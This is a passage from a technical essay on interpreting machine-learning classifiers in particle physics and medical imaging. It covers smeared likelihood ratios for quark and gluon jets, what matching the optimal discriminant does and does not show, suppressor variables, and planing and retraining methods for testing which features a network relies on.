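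The method needs a distance between jets, which Larkoski measures in units of energy. He requires the distance to stay the same when a particle with zero energy is added or when a particle splits into two that fly exactly parallel, because no detector could register either change. He uses the spectral energy mover's distance, which describes each jet by the angles between all pairs of its particles, each weighted by the product of the two energies. It measures how far these weights would have to shift to turn one jet's distribution of angles into the other's.

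Larkoski applied the method to 20,000 simulated quark jets and 20,000 simulated gluon jets with transverse momenta between 500 and 550 GeV, which required computing about 800 million distances. As he reduced ε from 30 to 10 GeV in steps of 5, the ROC curve improved smoothly. He infers that no single energy scale is especially important and that the optimal discriminant uses emissions at all scales. This agrees with the counting formula, in which every emission has the same weight.

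The experiment covers only a factor of three in ε, so the claim about "all scales" rests largely on theory. The neighbor counts are also biased, because each jet counts as one of its own neighbors. If a jet has five other quark jets and five other gluon jets nearby, the ratio of gluon to quark jets is 6/5 if it is a gluon jet and 5/6 if it is a quark jet. With one other jet of each kind nearby, the ratios are 2 and 1/2. Jets have fewer neighbors as ε shrinks, so even two identical classes would seem to separate better. Larkoski notes that jets count themselves, but uses this only to determine the smallest usable ε. How much of the improvement comes from this effect is unknown. Leaving each jet out of its own count would remove the effect.

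### How much data a small ε requires

If ε is too small, many jets have no neighbors from the other class, and the ratio is zero or infinite. With 40,000 jets, this happened to only a few percent of them at 10 GeV, which Larkoski took as the lower limit. The average distance from a jet to the nearest jet of the other class followed

19.4 · n^(−0.12) GeV,

where n is the number of jets in each class. For 20,000 jets, this is about 6 GeV. Halving the distance takes more than 300 times as many jets. Reaching 1 GeV, roughly the scale at which single particles matter, takes more than 10 billion, and even 10 million would need about a petabyte of storage and nearly a billion seconds of computing.

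The distance falls so slowly because pairs of very similar jets are rare. If Σ(d) is the probability that a random quark jet and a random gluon jet lie within a distance d of each other, the typical smallest distance among n such pairs satisfies n · Σ(d) = 1. In his 2026 lectures, Larkoski reports that an approximate calculation of Σ gives nearly a power law, but with an exponent about twice the measured one. For jets with a fixed mass, such as those from W or Higgs bosons, he expects an exponent near −1/2, subject to corrections. Halving the distance would then take only about four times as many jets, so smearing may be more practical for these jets.

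By the same arithmetic, a network trained on a realistic number of quark and gluon jets has to interpolate the likelihood ratio between examples that differ by several GeV. Larkoski suggests that adding the particle count as an input might help.

### Energy scales as a definition of interpretability

Larkoski proposes smearing as part of a definition of interpretability. In his view, interpreting a classifier in particle physics means identifying the "relevant physical energy scales" that it has learned to exploit, or at least any broader definition should include this. The definition doesn't depend on weights or architecture, so two networks that compute the same function get the same interpretation. It also doesn't require a list of candidate observables, which could omit the best one. But it doesn't explain the mechanism inside a network.

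It also leaves open whether a classifier uses the intended features. Smearing with a Gaussian weight of width ε instead of a sharp cutoff shows this in the medical example. When ε is very large, the smeared likelihood ratio does not depend on exposure and has an AUC of 0.915. At ε = 1, it subtracts 0.4 times the exposure from the spot brightness and reaches 0.933, and as ε approaches zero, it subtracts the full 0.8 and reaches 0.952. The improvement comes entirely from the exposure correction. The scanner mark supplies half of d², but the curve does not reveal it because the mark alone would have an AUC of 0.881 at every ε.

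The result also depends on the choice of distance. In the 2026 lectures, Larkoski admits that his choice is not unique and that he made it largely for convenience. In the simplest approximation, a single number describes a jet from a Higgs boson that decays into two bottom quarks, so these jets should form a one-dimensional space. Larkoski shows that their dimension is one under the ordinary distance but approaches two under the spectral distance.

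Adding a particle with almost no energy to a quark or gluon jet raises the particle count by one but hardly changes the distance, so smearing at any practical ε averages over jets with different counts. This blurs the particle count, which is the optimal observable in the simple approximation. A suitable distance is even harder to find outside physics. Two medical images, for example, can be nearly identical pixel by pixel but differ in the one spot that matters.

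The experiment with quark and gluon jets did not involve a trained network, even though the definition concerns what a machine has learned. Larkoski does give a formula for this case. With f(x) as the network's estimate of the likelihood ratio p₁/p₀, one averages it over the negatives near each input:

f(x | ε) = ∫ p₀(x′) f(x′) Θ(ε − d(x, x′)) dx′ / ∫ p₀(x′) Θ(ε − d(x, x′)) dx′.

If f is the true ratio, then p₀f equals p₁, and the result is the smeared likelihood ratio from before. If the result differs from that ratio at some ε, this would show that the network departs from the optimum at that scale or a larger one. Larkoski left this test to future work. His 2026 lectures use smeared densities for other purposes, such as searching for new particles by comparing the number of jets observed in a small region with the number expected from known physics. The distances for his 40,000 jets are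 already available, so testing an existing quark-gluon tagger would require little more than its scores for those jets.

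## What matching the optimum shows and does not show

If a network performs as well as the optimal discriminant, that result largely supports the conclusion that the network computes the likelihood ratio. Without further premises, it does not show that we understand the network or that the network uses the features we intended. Nor does performing worse than the optimum show, without further premises, that a network is flawed or uninterpretable.

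### "It matches the optimum, so it computes the likelihood ratio"

The proof of the Neyman-Pearson lemma shows how far this inference holds. Choose a false positive rate, and let A* be the optimal region with that rate, where r(x) > t. Suppose the network accepts a region A with the same false positive rate, and let D be the set of inputs on which the two rules disagree. Rearranging the integral from the proof gives

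TPR(A*) − TPR(A) = ∫_D |p₁(x) − t · p₀(x)| dx.

The integrand is never negative, so a network with no shortfall can disagree with the optimum only on inputs where r(x) equals t, which makes both decisions equally good, or on inputs that never occur because both densities are zero.

A match with the optimum at a single threshold determines which inputs fall in the network's selected region, but not how the network orders the inputs inside it. If the match holds along the whole ROC curve, it determines the region at every threshold, so the network's score must increase with the likelihood ratio on all inputs that occur. It does not determine the score's numerical scale.

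Real classifiers match the optimum only approximately, and a small dependence on something irrelevant lowers a classifier's performance very little. Suppose a network for the medical example adds 0.25 times the room temperature to the log-odds, with temperature measured in standard deviations from its usual value and independent of everything else. The AUC falls only from 0.952 to 0.951. But if the air conditioning fails and the temperature rises by ten standard deviations, the network multiplies its estimate of every patient's odds of disease by e^2.5, or about 12.

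D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic model in which an infection spreads at a rate β and lasts D days on average. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with 1.5%.

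D'Amour and colleagues found similar ambiguity in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. Average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease. Two of these had nearly identical calibration curves for the four camera types in the training data but clearly different curves for a fifth type.

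These experiments don't quite test the inference, because none of the networks was known to be optimal. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images, which would be very unlikely if both were close to the optimum. The experiments show that networks with equal performance can compute different functions, even on familiar inputs.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The positive strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and each closing one followed its partner, as in "(())". The negative strings broke both rules, so a network could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy, close to the optimum of 100%.

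Li and colleagues then used strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. No such string occurs in either class, so both densities are zero and the likelihood ratio is undefined. One group of networks accepted nearly all these strings, as a counting rule would, and another group rejected most of them. A small third group classified them by the first symbol alone. These networks cannot have been following that rule on the training distribution, because it misclassifies half of the negative training strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. With two or three layers, the result depended on the random seed and on settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

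Li and colleagues designed this task to be ambiguous, but natural data are ambiguous in the same way wherever a shortcut always accompanies the intended feature. If every cat in the training photographs lies on a couch and no dog does, the likelihood ratio for a photograph of a dog on a couch is undefined, and a network with perfect performance may classify it either way.

The inference is easier to defend if undefined cases never come up. Good held-out performance supports a claim about average performance on future data from the same source, and many classifiers are used on such data. But if the hospital buys a new camera, the classifier may receive unfamiliar inputs, and the ROC curve doesn't show how it will handle them. Li and colleagues found other evidence in the networks' attention patterns on ordinary strings, which usually predicted the rule a network would follow on unfamiliar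 ones.

### "So we understand it"

This step tacitly assumes that somebody understands the optimum. That is true in the medical example, where raising the exposure by one unit at constant spot brightness lowers the log-odds of disease by 2.22, which divides the odds by about 9. A radiologist can see why, because a spot that needed more exposure to look equally bright is less suspicious.

When the optimum comes from a generative surrogate, it is itself a black box, so a match shows that one black box agrees with another. Larkoski expects to learn little from looking at a learned function directly, because modern architectures combine nested functions with millions of parameters or more. His own formulas for jets are readable but approximate, so a match with one of them does not explain what the approximation omits.

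Even a fully readable optimum does not reveal the mechanism inside a network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that take the position of a pixel and return its color. Evaluating such a network at every position produces a picture that records the network's output for all possible inputs. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained another by conventional gradient descent to draw the same skull.

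Each hidden unit in these networks can also be drawn as a picture, which makes the internal differences easy to see. In the evolved network, separate parts handled separate regularities of the image. The trained network spread a single regularity across disconnected parts and mixed it with unrelated ones. Kumar and colleagues also varied individual weights and found that evolved networks were far better at changing one aspect of a picture while preserving the rest.

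Two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond differently when their weights change. The evidence comes from a toy setting in which each network draws a single image instead of classifying. Kumar and colleagues present it as a reason for discussion and expect some people to doubt that it matters. If a classifier will not be changed and will see familiar inputs, understanding the function it computes is enough to predict what it will do. Someone who plans to retrain it on another hospital's images might also need to understand the mechanism.

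According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), fully understanding a model may make it possible to predict its behavior on inputs unlike its training data, although detecting failures on such inputs remains a significant challenge. A match with the optimum cannot provide that understanding, because the optimum is undefined for inputs that neither class produces.

### "So it uses the intended features"

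The medical example contradicts this inference. Because its two classes share a covariance matrix, the log-likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant, with weights w = Σ⁻¹Δ. An equivalent condition is Σw = Δ, which for spot, exposure and mark reads

w₁ + 0.8 w₂ = 1,
0.8 w₁ + w₂ = 0,
w₃ = 5/3.

The second equation gives w₂ = −0.8 w₁, and substituting this into the first gives 0.36 w₁ = 1. The weights are therefore 2.78 for the spot, −2.22 for the exposure and 1.67 for the mark.

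A classifier that ignores the scanner mark can reach an AUC of at most 0.881, so the optimum must use the mark. Matching the optimum is therefore evidence that a network relies on the shortcut, which is the opposite of the inference's conclusion.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this structural problem from underspecification. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information missing from the photograph, so the best classifier for those photographs has to use the ink. The ink would be no help in a clinic where the classifier is used before the doctor has judged the lesion. *DDxBasis* (2026) describes another real counterpart of the scanner mark, the view position of a chest X-ray, which affects how a classifier ranks patients.

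The inference is sound if the designers first remove the shortcuts from the data. If the hospital sent sick and healthy patients to the same machine, for example, the optimal weight on the mark would be zero, and a network with a substantial weight on it would fall short of the optimum. But this requires knowing that the data contain no shortcuts, which is usually what is in doubt.

That premise is also stronger than it looks. If ears and whiskers identify every cat perfectly, the couch adds no information. But if the couch also separates the classes perfectly, a classifier that uses only the couch is optimal too. A classifier can therefore match the optimum with or without the shortcut, whereas in the medical example it needs the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues argue that many perception tasks are like the cat example, and their results suggest that enforcing the intended behavior in such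 tasks need not reduce performance on ordinary test data.

### Why exposure gets a large weight

Exposure has the same distribution in diseased and healthy images, yet its weight is larger in magnitude than that of the mark. This is because exposure differs between the classes among images with the same spot brightness. At a brightness of 1.6, the average exposure is 1.28 for healthy images and 0.48 for diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each class. A spot that is bright despite a short exposure therefore points to disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* describes this as a conditional dependence, in which the suppressor is independent of the class but becomes dependent on it once the other measurement is known. Using exposure raises the AUC from 0.760 to 0.881.

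*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of "importance", influence on the model's decision and statistical relation to the target. Exposure influences the decision but has no statistical relation to the target. Reading the weights as a list of symptoms confuses the two meanings and leads to the false conclusion that sick patients get short exposures.

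Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers about the same mistake. Researchers often train a classifier to tell two mental states apart and assume that large weights mark the brain regions involved. In the extreme case, a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut in the wrong place. One of their examples has two channels, with class means of +1.5 and −1.5 in the first and zero for both classes in the second. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

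Haufe and colleagues explain the discrepancy by the direction of the model. A forward model describes how a signal s produces the measurements,

x = a · s + noise,

where the pattern a records how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A classifier is a backward model, which recovers the signal from the measurements as ŝ = wᵀx. Its weights have to amplify the signal and cancel the noise at the same time, so they depend on the covariance of the noise as well as on the pattern. Large weights on a channel without any signal are therefore no sign of a poor classifier.

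They also prove that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, provided that the noise is uncorrelated with the recovered signal. For a single score the pattern is

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the measurements over both classes together. In other words, each entry is the covariance between a measurement and the score, divided by the variance of the score. For the optimal weights in the medical example, the formula gives a = Δ/d², which is 0.18 for the spot, 0 for the exposure and 0.30 for the mark. The pattern is proportional to the differences in class means, and the exposure has disappeared from it.

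In a simulation with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues compared the weights and patterns with the true pattern over 100 datasets. The signal made up only 10% of the data, and the rest was a distractor and noise. The weights of ordinary logistic regression correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalizing large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, while the patterns from the formula reached between 0.96 and 0.99. All the classifiers put large weights on a corner that contained the distractor but no signal, and they did this so consistently across datasets that a test would have found those weights statistically significant.

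The transformation is useful for finding where a signal appears but is a poor test of what a classifier relies on. The table shows its results for three classifiers from the medical example, with each pattern scaled so that its entry for the spot is 1.

| Classifier | Weights: spot, exposure, mark | Pattern: spot, exposure, mark |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for all three | 2.78, −2.22, 1.67 | 1, 0, 1.67 |
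| Optimal for spot and exposure | 2.78, −2.22, 0 | 1, 0, 0.68 |
| Spot alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.64, 0.33 |

The second classifier does not use the mark, but its pattern has a sizable entry for the mark because the classifier's score and the mark are correlated: both are higher in diseased images. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns cannot separate correlated processes. The third classifier does not use exposure either, but exposure appears in its pattern because its score still contains the noise that exposure causes. Haufe and colleagues also warn that a poor estimate of the signal produces a poor pattern.

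Correlating the score with exposure would be just as misleading. The equation 0.8 w₁ + w₂ = 0 means that the optimal score has no covariance with exposure within either class, and the large negative weight on exposure causes this. Of the three classifiers, only the one that ignores exposure has a score correlated with it. For a linear classifier, we have to look at the weights to learn which measurements it relies on, and at the pattern or the data to learn which measurements differ between the classes. Neither answer shows whether the designers intended the classifier to use a measurement. A deep network has no single list of weights, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that popular attribution methods also assign importance to suppressors.

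### "It falls short, so it is uninterpretable or flawed"

A gap between a network and its benchmark has several possible explanations, and some of them do not involve a fault in the network.

| Possible explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Noise in the test set or the training run | The gap changes substantially with new test data or another random seed |
| Too few training examples | The gap shrinks as the training set grows |
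| Limited capacity | A larger network does better on the same data |
| Deliberate exclusion of a shortcut | The network reaches the best performance possible without that input |
| A bad benchmark | The estimated optimum changes when one rebuilds the benchmark |

How much noise to allow for depends on the claim. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) studies comparisons between models in medical imaging and adds the variation between random seeds to the usual uncertainty, which raises the evidence needed to call one model better than another. Suppose a network's AUC is 0.008 below the optimum, with a standard error of 0.003 from the test set and a standard deviation of 0.004 between seeds. The gap is 2.7 times the test-set standard error, but only 1.6 times the combined uncertainty. The test-set standard error is enough for a claim about this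 particular trained network, but a claim that networks of this type cannot reach the optimum should also account for the variation between seeds, ideally by training several networks.

A shortage of training examples limits how much detail any network can learn, as Larkoski found for quark and gluon jets. If the optimum depends on finer detail than the examples can resolve, we should expect even a well-designed network to fall short of it. A lack of capacity is better described as a limitation of the network, though a designer may accept it to gain speed.

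A classifier can fall short of the optimum because it deliberately excludes a spurious feature. The classifier that uses only spot and exposure has an AUC 0.071 below the optimal one, and it is the one the radiologist wants. An engineer could close the gap only by adding the scanner mark. D'Amour and colleagues describe the general case, in which a predictor with the intended behavior cannot be optimal on the training distribution because a spurious feature carries information that nothing else does.

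The benchmark can also be wrong, as it was with the inflated optimum for top jets. Most of these alternatives no longer apply on a task with exactly known densities, unlimited samples and no shortcut, so a persistent gap there is evidence against the architecture or its training.

Falling short of the optimum would not make the network uninterpretable. The classifier that uses spot brightness alone has an AUC of 0.760, far below the optimum, and it is the easiest to understand. A network that falls short may also compute something simpler than the likelihood ratio, but its interpreter can no longer study the optimum in place of the network.

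### Where a match is strong evidence

If the optimum is known and readable, a match can reveal a lot about a network from its scores alone. In the medical example, a classifier that ignores either the mark or the spot cannot exceed an AUC of 0.881, and one that ignores exposure cannot exceed 0.915. A network that reaches 0.952 on a large test set must therefore use all three measurements, including the shortcut.

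If the network's scores also rank almost all pairs of images in the same order as the optimal weighted sum, then on images of this kind the network computes approximately that sum, or an increasing function of it. This description gives specific predictions, such as how much a stronger mark would raise the score. An experiment with altered images could test these predictions, and a wrong description would probably fail.

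The simplest imaging task of Zhou, Li and Anastasio, a fixed spot in Laplacian noise, provides a real case. Its log-likelihood ratio is

log r = (1/c) · Σᵢ (|xᵢ| − |xᵢ − sᵢ|).

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, sᵢ is the brightness that the spot adds there, and c is the scale of the noise. No term can exceed sᵢ/c, so extreme pixels have limited influence, unlike in a linear score. The convolutional network nearly matched this formula, while the linear network's AUC was 0.059 lower. With 200 test images per class, that difference is a little over two standard errors, or more after accounting for both networks having scored the same images. The convolutional network probably did better because it learned to limit the influence of extreme pixels, as the formula does, although it was trained only on images and labels.

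## Removing a feature from the data and retraining

If nobody can write down the optimal discriminant, the designers of a network need an experiment to find out which features matter. They can remove a feature from the training data, train a new network and measure how much worse it performs. A hospital that suspects its network relies on the scanner mark could crop out the corner of every image where the mark appears.

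Cropping works only if the feature occupies its own part of the input. The mass of a jet doesn't, because it depends on the energies and directions of all the particles, so a network can compute it even if it is not listed as an input. Planing handles such variables by changing the weight of each example while leaving the inputs unchanged.

### How planing works

The name comes from Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, who borrowed it from the carpenter's technique for smoothing a surface. After choosing a variable m, one gives every example i the weight

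wᵢ = 1 / [C · p(mᵢ | class of i)],

where C is the same constant for both classes. Examples with a common value of m count for little and examples with a rare value count for a lot, so the weighted histogram of m is flat in both classes. A new network then trains on the weighted data. The fall in AUC, measured on weighted test data, indicates how much information m carried.

A little algebra shows what the new network can still learn. Within each class, p(x) = p(m) · p(x | m), and the weights cancel the first factor. The likelihood ratio of the planed data is therefore

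p(x | m, positive) / p(x | m, negative) = r(x) / r(m),

where r(m) is the likelihood ratio of m alone. If m contains all the useful information, this ratio is 1 everywhere and the AUC falls to 0.5. Otherwise the new network learns what the rest of the input adds for someone who already knows m.

Planing a variable is different from deleting it. The table compares the two for the medical example, assuming that every new network is optimal.

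| Measurement removed | AUC after planing | AUC after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Mark | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Spot | 0.934 | 0.881 |
| Exposure | 0.952 | 0.915 |
| Spot and mark | 0.827 | 0.500 |

The two methods agree on the mark, which is independent of the other measurements. Deleting the spot brightness also makes the exposure useless, but planing the brightness does not, because among images with equally bright spots the diseased ones have shorter exposures. Exposure is a suppressor, so r(m) is already 1 and planing it has no effect. Planing therefore cannot show that the network needs exposure.

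### The jet-image tests of 2015

Chang and colleagues took the weighting from *Jet-Images*, by de Oliveira, Kagan and colleagues (2015). De Oliveira and colleagues trained networks on images of 25 by 25 pixels to distinguish W boson jets from ordinary quark and gluon jets. The networks outperformed every pair of standard observables the researchers tried, including the jet mass combined with τ₂₁, which is small when a jet has two prongs. To find out what else the networks had learned, the researchers weighted the jets so that mass, τ₂₁ and transverse momentum had nearly the same joint distribution in both classes.

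A network trained on the original jets still did clearly better than chance on the weighted ones, though much worse than before. A network trained with the weights did significantly better. The formula for the planed likelihood ratio suggests that this is because the original score approximates r(x), which includes the factor r(m), and that factor is only noise in the weighted data. If weights give the scanner mark the same Gaussian distribution in both classes, the original optimal classifier has an AUC of 0.798 and a retrained one reaches 0.881, so testing without retraining understates how much information remains.

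Weighted jets form a population that does not occur in nature, so de Oliveira and colleagues added a test without weights. They kept only jets with a mass between 79 and 81 GeV, τ₂₁ between 0.19 and 0.21, and transverse momentum between 250 and 255 GeV. These observables hardly vary within these windows, yet the original networks still separated the classes.

Both tests suggested that the networks were using color flow. Their scores correlated with the brightness of pixels between the two subjets, where color flow concentrates the radiation of a W jet. The jet pull angle, an observable designed to measure color flow, explained only part of the remaining performance.

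### A toy problem and a hypothetical particle

Chang and colleagues turned the weighting into a step-by-step procedure: plane one variable, retrain, look for the next, and repeat until the AUC reaches 0.5. They assume that a deep network with ample training comes close to the Bayes error, and therefore that a fall in AUC reflects the data rather than poor training.

Each step involved training two kinds of network. The linear network had no hidden layers, so it could only threshold a weighted sum of its inputs. The deep network had three hidden layers of 50 units. If the deep network does better, some of the information must be in a nonlinear function of the inputs.

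In the toy problem, each example is a point with coordinates x, y and z. The background points are spread evenly. The signal points are denser inside a circle in the x-y plane, and their density also changes steadily with z.

| Inputs | Variables planed | AUC, linear network | AUC, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | None | 0.613 | 0.812 |
| x, y, z and radius | None | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| x, y, z | Radius | 0.610 | 0.610 |
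| x, y, z | Radius and height | 0.508 | 0.500 |

Planing the radius lowers the deep network's performance to that of the linear network. The linear network's performance barely changes because it could not use the radius to begin with. As expected, the remaining signal is linear, since only the height is left. When both variables are planed, the deep network performs no better than chance.

The second problem is closer to real physics. A hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′, has a mass of 1,000 GeV and decays into an electron and a positron. In background events, a photon produces the same pair. The networks received the energy and momentum of both particles. The natural observable is the invariant mass of the pair, which clusters around 1,000 GeV for the Z′ and falls off smoothly for the photon.

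In the first version, the Z′ has vector couplings, so it interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, as the photon does. The deep network had an AUC of 0.989 and the linear one 0.746. After planing the invariant mass, these fell to 0.494 and 0.506. Theory predicts this result, because the invariant mass is the only difference between the two classes. Several other observables, such as the directions of the two particles, had also looked different before planing, but only because they depend on the mass.

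In the second version, the Z′ interacts only with left-handed particles. Planing the mass left the linear network with an AUC of 0.627, so the data still contained other information that separated the classes. Histograms of the planed data showed that the electron in Z′ events usually had a larger absolute rapidity, which measures how closely a particle follows the beam, than the positron. The difference between the two absolute rapidities had a correlation of 0.90 with the linear network's output before its final activation function. Planing this difference together with the mass reduced the AUCs to 0.524 for the linear network and 0.532 for the deep one.

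The last value is slightly above 0.5. Ten networks with different starting weights varied by only 0.0025, so chance in training does not explain the excess. Errors in the planing weights might explain it, since all ten networks shared those errors. Chang and colleagues suggest planing the mass and both rapidities, which would show how much of the excess comes from physics.

### Saturation

Chang and colleagues pair planing with a test they call saturation, which adds an observable to the raw inputs instead of taking one away. Since the observable is a function of the raw inputs, adding it cannot change the optimal performance. If the AUC rises, the network had not learned everything the observable contains. In the toy problem, adding the radius helped the linear network a great deal but raised the deep network's AUC only from 0.812 to 0.814. For the Z′ with vector couplings, adding the mass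 raised the deep network's AUC from 0.9885 to 0.9890.

De Oliveira and colleagues used a variant that combines an observable with the trained network's score. Adding τ₂₁ did not improve the classification, but adding the jet mass did, so the networks had not fully learned the mass. This finding is useful because it identifies a shortfall without requiring a benchmark.

If adding an observable does not improve performance, either the network has already learned the useful information in it or there is none. For the Z′, planing distinguishes these cases, because removing the mass lowers the AUC from 0.989 to about 0.49. This large drop is also easier to measure than a rise of 0.0005. Adding observables one at a time can also miss information. De Oliveira and colleagues give the example of two random signs whose product matters. Each sign is independent of the product, so testing either one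 alone shows no effect, even though the two together determine the product.

### The new network is not the old one

Planing and deletion both measure the performance of a new network trained on the altered data, so the result reflects the information in the data and may not reflect what the original network used.

Suppose the scanner leaves identical marks in two corners of each image, and the original network uses only the left one. If the hospital crops the left corner and retrains, the new network can use the right mark, and the AUC stays at 0.952. The hospital might wrongly conclude that the original network had not used the left mark. Planing the left mark would make the right one useless too, so the AUC would fall to 0.881. But it would fall by the same amount if the original network had used only the right mark.

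Correlated variables often lose information together in this way. In *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers*, Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2019) planed jet mass and looked at how other observables changed. One, which measures how far a jet's energy spreads around a single axis, lost much of its power to separate the classes. The corresponding observable for two axes had nearly the same distribution in both classes before planing but separated them afterwards, much as exposure does in the medical example once spot brightness is planed.

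How much we can learn about the original network from a fall in AUC depends on how close that network was to the optimum. If it was close, its score approximated r(x), which includes r(m), so it must have used the information in m, whichever part of the input that came from. If it was far from the optimum, the fall may come from removing information that it never used. Jet mass in the study by de Oliveira and colleagues is an example, because planing removes all of the mass information, including the part their networks had failed to learn.

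### Weights without histograms

Chang and colleagues computed the weights by sorting examples into bins and inverting the histogram. All examples in a bin receive the same weight, so differences between the classes within a bin remain, and sparse bins give noisy weights. Bradshaw and colleagues saw remaining differences like these near the ends of the mass range but judged their effect on training to be small.

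More variables make the problem much worse. With 50 bins per variable, three variables need 125,000 bins, so a million examples average eight per bin. Five variables need more than 300 million bins, and nearly all of them would be empty.

A classifier can supply the weights instead, as Chang and colleagues anticipated. It learns to separate the two classes using only the variables to be planed, and the learned likelihood ratio then gives the weight for each negative example, as in the reweighting check on a trained network. The resulting distributions are not flat, but planing only requires them to match between the two classes.

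*Neural Networks for Full Phase-space Reweighting and Parameter Tuning* (Andreassen and Nachman, 2019) developed such weights for another purpose, to make one physics simulation resemble another. Each simulated event contained about 100 particles, which gives far too many variables for a histogram. After weighting, the two simulations agreed closely in the number of particles per jet and in two complicated observables chosen because they are hard to match. *Neural Conditional Reweighting* (Nachman and Thaler, 2021) extended the method to match the distribution of some variables at given values of others.

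These weights work only if every region occupied by one class also contains examples of the other. If all the cats lie on couches and none of the dogs do, no weighting can make couches equally common in both classes. A poorly trained weighting classifier also leaves traces of the feature in the data, and these are harder to notice than a jagged histogram.

### Keeping a tagger from learning the mass

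Physicists also use planing to build classifiers that rely less on a chosen variable. They often search for a new particle by looking for a bump in the distribution of jet mass, above a smooth background. If a tagger has learned the particle's mass, the background jets it accepts are mainly those near that mass, and they form a bump too. Bradshaw and colleagues found this even though their networks did not receive the mass as an input.

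One study compared several remedies on two-pronged jets. Planing trains the network on jets whose mass distribution is flat in both classes. A method based on principal component analysis (PCA) rescales the inputs separately in each range of mass. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the mass from the tagger's score, and the tagger is penalized when those predictions are accurate. The AUCs are for unweighted test jets.

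| Method | AUC | Average training time |
|---|---|---|
| No decorrelation | 0.872 | 7 minutes |
| PCA | 0.829 | 7 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 0.807 | 14 hours |
| Planing | 0.778 | 7 minutes |

Here the AUC falls in exchange for a less distorted background. For most true positive rates, planing distorted the mass distribution about half as much as the PCA method. For jets with three or four prongs, planing and adversarial training gave very similar trade-offs between distortion and background rejection.

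Planing does not guarantee that the score is independent of the mass. It removes the reward for learning the mass, but the score can still vary with mass if, for example, the prongs are easier to recognize in heavier jets. Kasieczka and Shih (2020), in *DisCo Fever*, instead penalize the dependence directly, with the loss

L = L_classifier + λ · dCorr²(mass, score),

where the second term covers only background jets. The distance correlation, dCorr, is zero only if the two quantities are independent, whereas an ordinary correlation can be zero when they have a nonlinear relationship. Raising λ trades background rejection for independence. Planing offers no such control. In a test with W jets, it performed as well as the penalty did at the same degree of independence, but a larger λ could reduce the dependence further.

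Planing is not always the best choice. *Interaction networks for the identification of boosted H → bb̄ decays* (2019) compared a similar reweighting with adversarial training and with a procedure that adjusts the tagger to preserve the background's mass distribution. The adjustment procedure gave the least dependence on mass, with about the same accuracy.

The same approach can remove a known shortcut. If the hospital removes the scanner mark from the data and retrains, the optimal network for the new data gives the mark no weight. But someone first has to suspect the mark and measure it.

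### Removing and retraining outside physics

Machine learning researchers use retraining to judge attribution methods, which score each part of an input for its importance to a decision. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. The test replaces the highest-scoring pixels of every image with a fixed value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures the fall in accuracy. If those pixels are important, accuracy should fall faster than when random pixels are removed. Without retraining, the network might fail because the altered images are unfamiliar, whatever the removed pixels contained.

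The version of this test for tabular data is similar to the deletion column in the medical example. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) replaces each top-ranked feature with its average in both the training and test data, then trains a model from scratch.

Images contain a lot of redundant information, so accuracy can survive heavy removal. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, for three attribution methods on CIFAR-10, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. The original network may still have used many of those pixels, since a new network can learn to manage with the rest. Removal can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels are a new cue. For example, a retrained network could identify a cat from a cat-shaped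 hole in the image.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, object that attribution describes what a model has learned, whereas a retrained model fits whatever information remains in the data. When they removed 90% of the features from three image collections, all three attribution methods they tested did worse than random removal. They trace much of this to pixels with negative scores, which count against the correct class in the original network. The test leaves these pixels in place, and a retrained network can use them as evidence for that class.

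Their remedy keeps the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them. It also freezes the original network's hidden layers and retrains only the final layer, so the test stays closer to that network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The method that theory favored now came first on all three small collections. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because nobody knows the true importance of the pixels. On a larger transformer network, the same method did barely better than chance.

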